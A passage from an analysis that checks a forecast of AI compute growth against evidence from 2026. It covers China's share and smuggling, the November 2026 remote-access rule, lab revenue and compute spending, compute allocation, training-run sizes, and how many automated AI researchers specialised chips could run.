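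Huawei's output since then suggests that the omission made little difference. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Dean was about right on chip quality, since Huawei's Ascend 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100, the standard chip in 2023 and 2024. He was wrong about quantity, mainly because of memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026.

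China's measured share is also below Dean's 13 or 14%. Using customs records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI found that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China, compared with 72% in the US. The American share is rising, and was 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Dean's figure for China is higher partly because he includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

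Smuggling accounts for much of China's supply. Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, another 3%. The estimate combines two methods, one based on chips that went missing on the way to legitimate buyers and the other on sales by Chinese dealers. Its 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected.

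#### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could generally rent American chips legally in third countries before a US rule restricted the practice on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, unless the buyer is American-owned.

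This applies directly to the overseas compute that Dean added to China's total, and it weakens his assumption of lax controls to a degree that depends on enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict action on rental, smuggling and legal exports would widen the American lead in 2027 from 6 times China's compute to 12 times. If the US has about 75% of the world's compute, a twelvefold lead would leave China with about 6%, half of Dean's figure. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between strictness and deal-making is more likely.

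Legal exports could instead raise China's share. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that exporting 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as about one H100e, so these exports would amount to roughly 6% of the world's stock.

#### Has China pooled its compute?

In the scenario, Chinese AI companies begin pooling their chips in 2026 and have nearly finished by 2027. The evidence is indirect, but most of it suggests that the companies operate separately. Epoch AI was still tracking the revenue of six leading Chinese AI firms in October 2026. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses DeepSeek's own computing resources and a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips.

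China's largest sites are also small for a national project. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is among the biggest. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that the campus has 81,000 H100e in operation, 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many users. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will reach only 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

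Some evidence points to central direction in China. The state plans data centre construction through its East Data West Compute programme, which Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, describes as an effort to expand national computing capacity. Huawei has also become a more important chip supplier as American supplies tighten. Both could make it easier to pool chips later, but a common plan or supplier doesn't put the chips under one developer. If they stay divided among developers, China's largest AI project will have far less than the 12% in the forecast, even if the national total is right.

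### Paying for the leader's share

Dean expects the leading company's revenue to grow fast enough to pay for its compute. He models both on OpenAI.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1 billion | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |
| Compute cost | $1.8 billion | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |

To estimate growth in compute spending, Dean divides the 3.4x annual growth in the company's compute by the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar. With a 1.4x improvement, spending grows about 2.4x a year. In his forecast, revenue overtakes compute costs in 2026, although the company has other expenses. His section on usage gives compute costs of $30 billion for 2026 and $120 billion for 2027, without explaining the difference.

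For revenue, he starts from OpenAI's results for 2023 and 2024 and assumes that growth will slow from fourfold to about threefold a year. A LessWrong commenter objected that the claim of yearly tripling for AI companies seemed to come from two data points about one company. The reply was that, although there were only about two years of data, they included several measurements a year, and that the forecasting company FutureSearch had separately worked out, product by product, how a developer could reach $100 billion in revenue by mid-2027.

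The objection was reasonable in 2025, but revenue has since grown faster than Dean projected. You and Bye (2026) found in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. These figures are run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year, so they exceed annual totals when a company is growing. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $65 billion at the end of July. Even if it stayed at $65 billion for the rest of the year, Anthropic would earn about $48 billion in 2026, slightly more than Dean's $45 billion. The same calculation for OpenAI, whose run rate was just over $40 billion in August, gives about $33 billion.

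Compute spending has also outpaced the forecast. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, as Dean forecast, but its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, when Dean had forecast $40 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which puts it on course for about $30 billion over the year. Together, the two companies will spend about twice what Dean expected of a single leader, and they are bidding against each other for the same chips. That makes it more likely that leading developers will take a growing share of the world's compute, but less certain that any one of them will reach 20%.

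## From a company's chips to training runs and automated researchers

Dean estimates that the leading AI company used almost three quarters of its compute in 2024 to train models and serve customers. He forecasts that by late 2027 its largest use will be research experiments, because AI systems will be doing most of the research and will need chips to test their ideas.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 | H100e in 2024 | H100e in late 2027 |
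|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100,000 | 3.0 million |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% | 50,000 | 3.3 million |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% | 10,000 | 5.3 million |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 2,500 | 0.9 million |
| Outside customers | 33% | 28% | 13% | 82,500 | 2.0 million |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% | 5,000 | 0.6 million |

The last two columns show each share multiplied by the company's average total, which rises from 250,000 H100e in 2024 to 15 million in the last quarter of 2027. Every use gets more chips as a result. Customers get 24 times as many, even though their share falls by more than half, and experiments get over 500 times as many.

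The share of compute used for training halves because Dean expects no large pre-training run in 2027. The company keeps post-training the model it built in 2026, and doesn't spread that work to new sites, partly because more copies of the model's parameters would be harder to protect from theft. Synthetic data, which AI models write for training other models, stays at about a fifth because post-training needs a lot of it. The share for experiments grows because automated researchers generate ideas easily, which leaves testing as the bottleneck. Dean limits the researchers' own share to 6% because running more of them would leave too few chips to test their ideas. The share for serving customers falls because the company delays releasing its best models, which are more valuable to it as researchers.

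The evidence for the 2024 column is thin. Dean supports the 40% for training with two jobs, a pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months and post-training on the same number for two and a half. Together, these would occupy an average of only 54,000 chips over the year, or 22% of the total. For customers, he starts from a tweet in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was generating 100 billion words a day, then scales that figure up for growth during the year. He supports the later columns only with the reasoning above.

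Anthropic has since released figures that allow a partial check of Dean's forecast. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to see how developers allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research and development (R&D) compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Dean's shares for 2026 imply about 6% for running AI researchers and 1% for alignment. The figures for AI-driven research are only loosely comparable, because Anthropic's may include experiments that AI agents launched, which Dean counts separately.

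AI agents' share of a company's compute may exceed Dean's 6% ceiling. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. If that use took up 1% of the company's compute, it would pass 6% within three months at that pace, unless a shortage of chips for experiments limits it, as Dean expects.

Dean has changed his overall split of compute very little since the forecast. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example company that puts 66% of its compute into improving AI capabilities, compared with the forecast's 69% for 2026.

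### The training runs

The scenario's leading company trains its model Agent-1 from July 2025 to February 2026. Dean puts the average world stock in that period at 18 million H100e. The company uses 9% of it and devotes 40% of that to training, which gives 648,000 H100e. Their combined peak speed is 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ at 30% utilisation. Eight months is about 21 million seconds, so the run uses 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 200 times as much as GPT-4.

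| Model | Training period | H100e in training | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 240,000 | 10²⁷ |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 650,000 | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 1.9 million | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-3 | Mar 2027 – Aug 2027 | 2.3 million | a further 10²⁸ |
| Agent-4 | Aug 2027 – Dec 2027 | 2.9 million | a further 10²⁸ |

This method counts all of the company's training compute for the period toward one model, so the totals are closer to upper limits than to likely sizes. For 2024, Dean estimates that OpenAI used about 10²⁷ FLOP for all its training, but only 3 × 10²⁶ for its largest pre-training run.

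Agent-1 would also have needed more chips than any single site had. xAI's Colossus 1 opened in August 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, and the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. On that trend, no site had the necessary 648,000 H100e until about March 2026, after Agent-1 was due to be finished. A company could have trained it across several sites, and Dean thought OpenAI might connect two or three for its largest runs.

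Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter on LessWrong, objected that Nvidia's product schedule would make growth less smooth than Dean's chart suggested. Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have up to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, equivalent to 1.25 million H100s and enough to train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 16-bit precision. Companies would have little reason to build much larger sites with Blackwell, because Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, was due soon afterwards and would be about twice as fast. Nesov concluded that training runs in late 2026 would use at most 10²⁸ FLOP, which would take 2 GW of Blackwell chips. Growth would then pause for some months while companies built data centres for Rubin. Nesov thought runs above 1 to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP were very unlikely in late 2027.

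Dean largely agreed, pointing out that his chart had an early version of Agent-2 at 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2026 and Rubin coming into use in early 2027. Nesov had also argued that Rubin Ultra, due a year after Rubin, gave companies another reason to pace their building. Dean accepted this too, but said that by then the scenario's automated researchers would be creating urgent demand for chips, so his answer for 2027 depends on AI already speeding up research. Rubin began shipping only recently, so if Nesov was right, the pause should be happening now.

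In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures for 2025 was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Compute was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but it was extremely uncertain because so little is public about training compute.

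The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is half of Agent-0's compute and an eighth of Agent-1's. Dean's forecast was roughly in line with past growth, since Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at that rate from GPT-4, released in March 2023, would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by March 2026.

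Larger runs could have happened without outsiders knowing. Developers disclose some totals, such as OpenAI's power capacity and Anthropic's compute costs, but these don't show how much went into one model. Single sites now have enough hardware to train an Agent-1. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 H100e when Epoch AI ranked it the largest, which is enough for 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in seven months at 30% utilisation. Agent-2 is much further off, because Colossus 2, which is now the largest site and has about 1.2 million H100e, would need almost two years to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

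If total compute grew on schedule and the largest training run did not, companies probably used the extra compute for post-training, experiments and a larger number of smaller models. Dean expected that shift, but mostly in 2027.

### How many AI researchers the chips could run

To estimate how many AI researchers the company could run, Dean uses the specialised chip he imagines it designing for 2027. The chip would have 17.8 terabytes (TB) of high-bandwidth memory and read it at 720 TB a second. He works out how many parallel copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,000 of these chips.

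At 4 bits each, the model's parameters fill 5 TB of a chip's memory. Dean sets aside 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for the copies' caches. A cache stores the results of processing everything a copy has read and written, so the chip doesn't have to repeat that work for each new token. Dean assumes 20,000 tokens per copy and calculates that a cache of that length takes 25 gigabytes. One chip therefore holds 440 copies, and 1,000 chips hold 440,000. To generate the next token for every copy, the chip must read the parameters and all the caches, 16 TB in total. It can do this 45 times a second, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second.

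The company could have faster researchers by running fewer of them. Suppose it spreads the model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on them. Together the chips read 7,200 TB a second, and they must read about 5.3 TB to produce one token for every copy, so each copy produces about 1,350 tokens a second. But 1,000 chips would then run only 1,000 copies, and their combined output would fall from 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

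Dean expects the company to choose something in between. In early 2027, for example, it could arrange 4,000 chips in groups of four and run 300 copies on each group. That gives 300,000 copies, each running at 230 tokens a second, as in his table.

| 2027 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised chips | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Parallel copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
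| Tokens a second per copy | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Parameters | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 5 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Assumed ability | Superhuman coder | Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligence |
| Assumed speed-up of AI research | 4x | 10x | 50x | 2,000x |

Dean's summary gives a larger workforce for the end of 2027 than his table does: about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. Even if every token were a whole word, that would be almost twice the output of the table's 600,000 copies. The table shows quarterly averages, but its figures rise by only about a fifth each quarter, too slowly for averaging to explain the gap. Dean's 10,000 chips could match the summary only if each copy's cache shrank from 25 GB to less than 15 GB. The table is the better guide because its numbers follow from his calculation.

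Existing hardware comes close to the chip Dean imagined. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 processors with 13.4 TB of high-bandwidth memory, which can be read at 576 TB a second. Nvidia had sold about 27,000 of these racks by the end of 2025. About 12,500 racks would match the bandwidth of Dean's 10,000 chips, but they would amount to 2.25 million H100e, or 15% of the company's compute instead of 6%.

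Dean also assumes that chips read their memory at full rated speed. Epoch AI fitted a model to 111 real test runs and found that Nvidia systems achieved about 30% of their rated bandwidth and lost another 5 milliseconds on each step. Operators can recover much of the lost speed with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. This roughly triples generation speed when memory is the limit. With all three adjustments, Dean's slowest case drops from 45 tokens a second to 38, provided the model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so that arithmetic doesn't become the limit. The speed he chose for early 2027 drops from 230 to about 150. The fastest case drops from 1,350 to about 400, because the 5-millisecond delay then takes up most of each step.

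Longer tasks would reduce the number of copies. Coding agents can accumulate several hundred thousand tokens, far more than the 20,000 Dean allows. At 128,000 tokens, each of his chips would hold 69 copies instead of 440. Newer models such as the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6 partly avoid this by compressing the cache.

Dean's estimate of 600,000 copies still looks reasonable beside an estimate made from memory production. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated how many agents the world could run on the chips that memory makers' projected 2025–2027 shipments would allow. With today's best models, the chips could run roughly 33 to 170 million agents at once. Running day and night, those agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Dean's copies use about 1% of the world's compute, so scaling them up to all of it gives 60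 million, which is within Li and Bye's range.

Dean relies on the scenario for how capable the copies would be. In it, the model becomes superintelligent even as it shrinks. He argues that the human brain may be equivalent to a model of about 1 trillion parameters and is probably well short of the most efficient design possible. If so, a superhuman model of that size could exist, but that is no reason to think a company would find it within a year. There is better evidence that a model can be made smaller and still perform as well. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

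Shrinking the model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion has only a modest effect on the size and speed of the workforce, because the chips spend most of their time reading caches. If the caches stayed the same size, 10,000 chips in groups of four could run 600,000 copies of the smaller model at about 410 tokens a second, or 600,000 copies of the original at about 260. The assumed gain in ability matters far more. Without it, the company would have hundreds of thousands of fast assistants, but Dean's hardware figures would give no reason to expect research to go 2,000 times faster.

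### Serving customers with scarce chips

Dean calls H100e a strong proxy for both training and inference (running finished models). Measurements from 2026 suggest that it increasingly understates inference capacity. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit processing power grew 2.6-fold. The index behind this result, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), also accounts for memory and communication between chips. If this gap in growth rates lasted two years, each H100e would support about three times as much agent work as at the start.

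Nvidia reports an even larger gain from Rubin. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) says that, by the company's own measurement, a Rubin rack running coding agents produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation. This is a manufacturer's best case, but it is far above the gain of about 1.2 times in processing per watt that Dean expected from Rubin over the B200. His estimate of AI researchers avoids part of this problem because he calculated it from bandwidth.

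In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens from people and businesses was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. It inferred demand from rough proxies, such as the tokens Google processes, and couldn't tell how much of the growth came from small, cheap models. But even capacity growth of 4.6-fold a year wouldn't keep up. Such rapid growth in demand might seem to contradict Dean's expectation that customers would get a falling share of the leading company's compute.

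So far, Anthropic's spending fits Dean's expectation. Press reports compiled by Epoch AI imply that in 2025 it spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion, or 40% of the total, on compute for customers. In the first half of 2026, customers accounted for less than a third of an $8.9 billion compute bill, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Dean forecast a customer share of 30% for 2025 and 28% for 2026. The size of the fall is uncertain because the 2025 figures come from projections made near the end of that year. Anthropic also reduced customers' usage quotas at peak hours while most of its compute went to R&D.

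The drop to 13% by late 2027 would be harder to achieve. In Dean's figures, the company earns about $40,000 in 2026 for each H100e that serves customers, and would need to earn almost $80,000 in 2027 while holding back its best models. If chips keep improving at inference as fast as Li measured, each H100e could do about 1.8 times as much work a year later. That would nearly be enough, but only if prices per token held steady.
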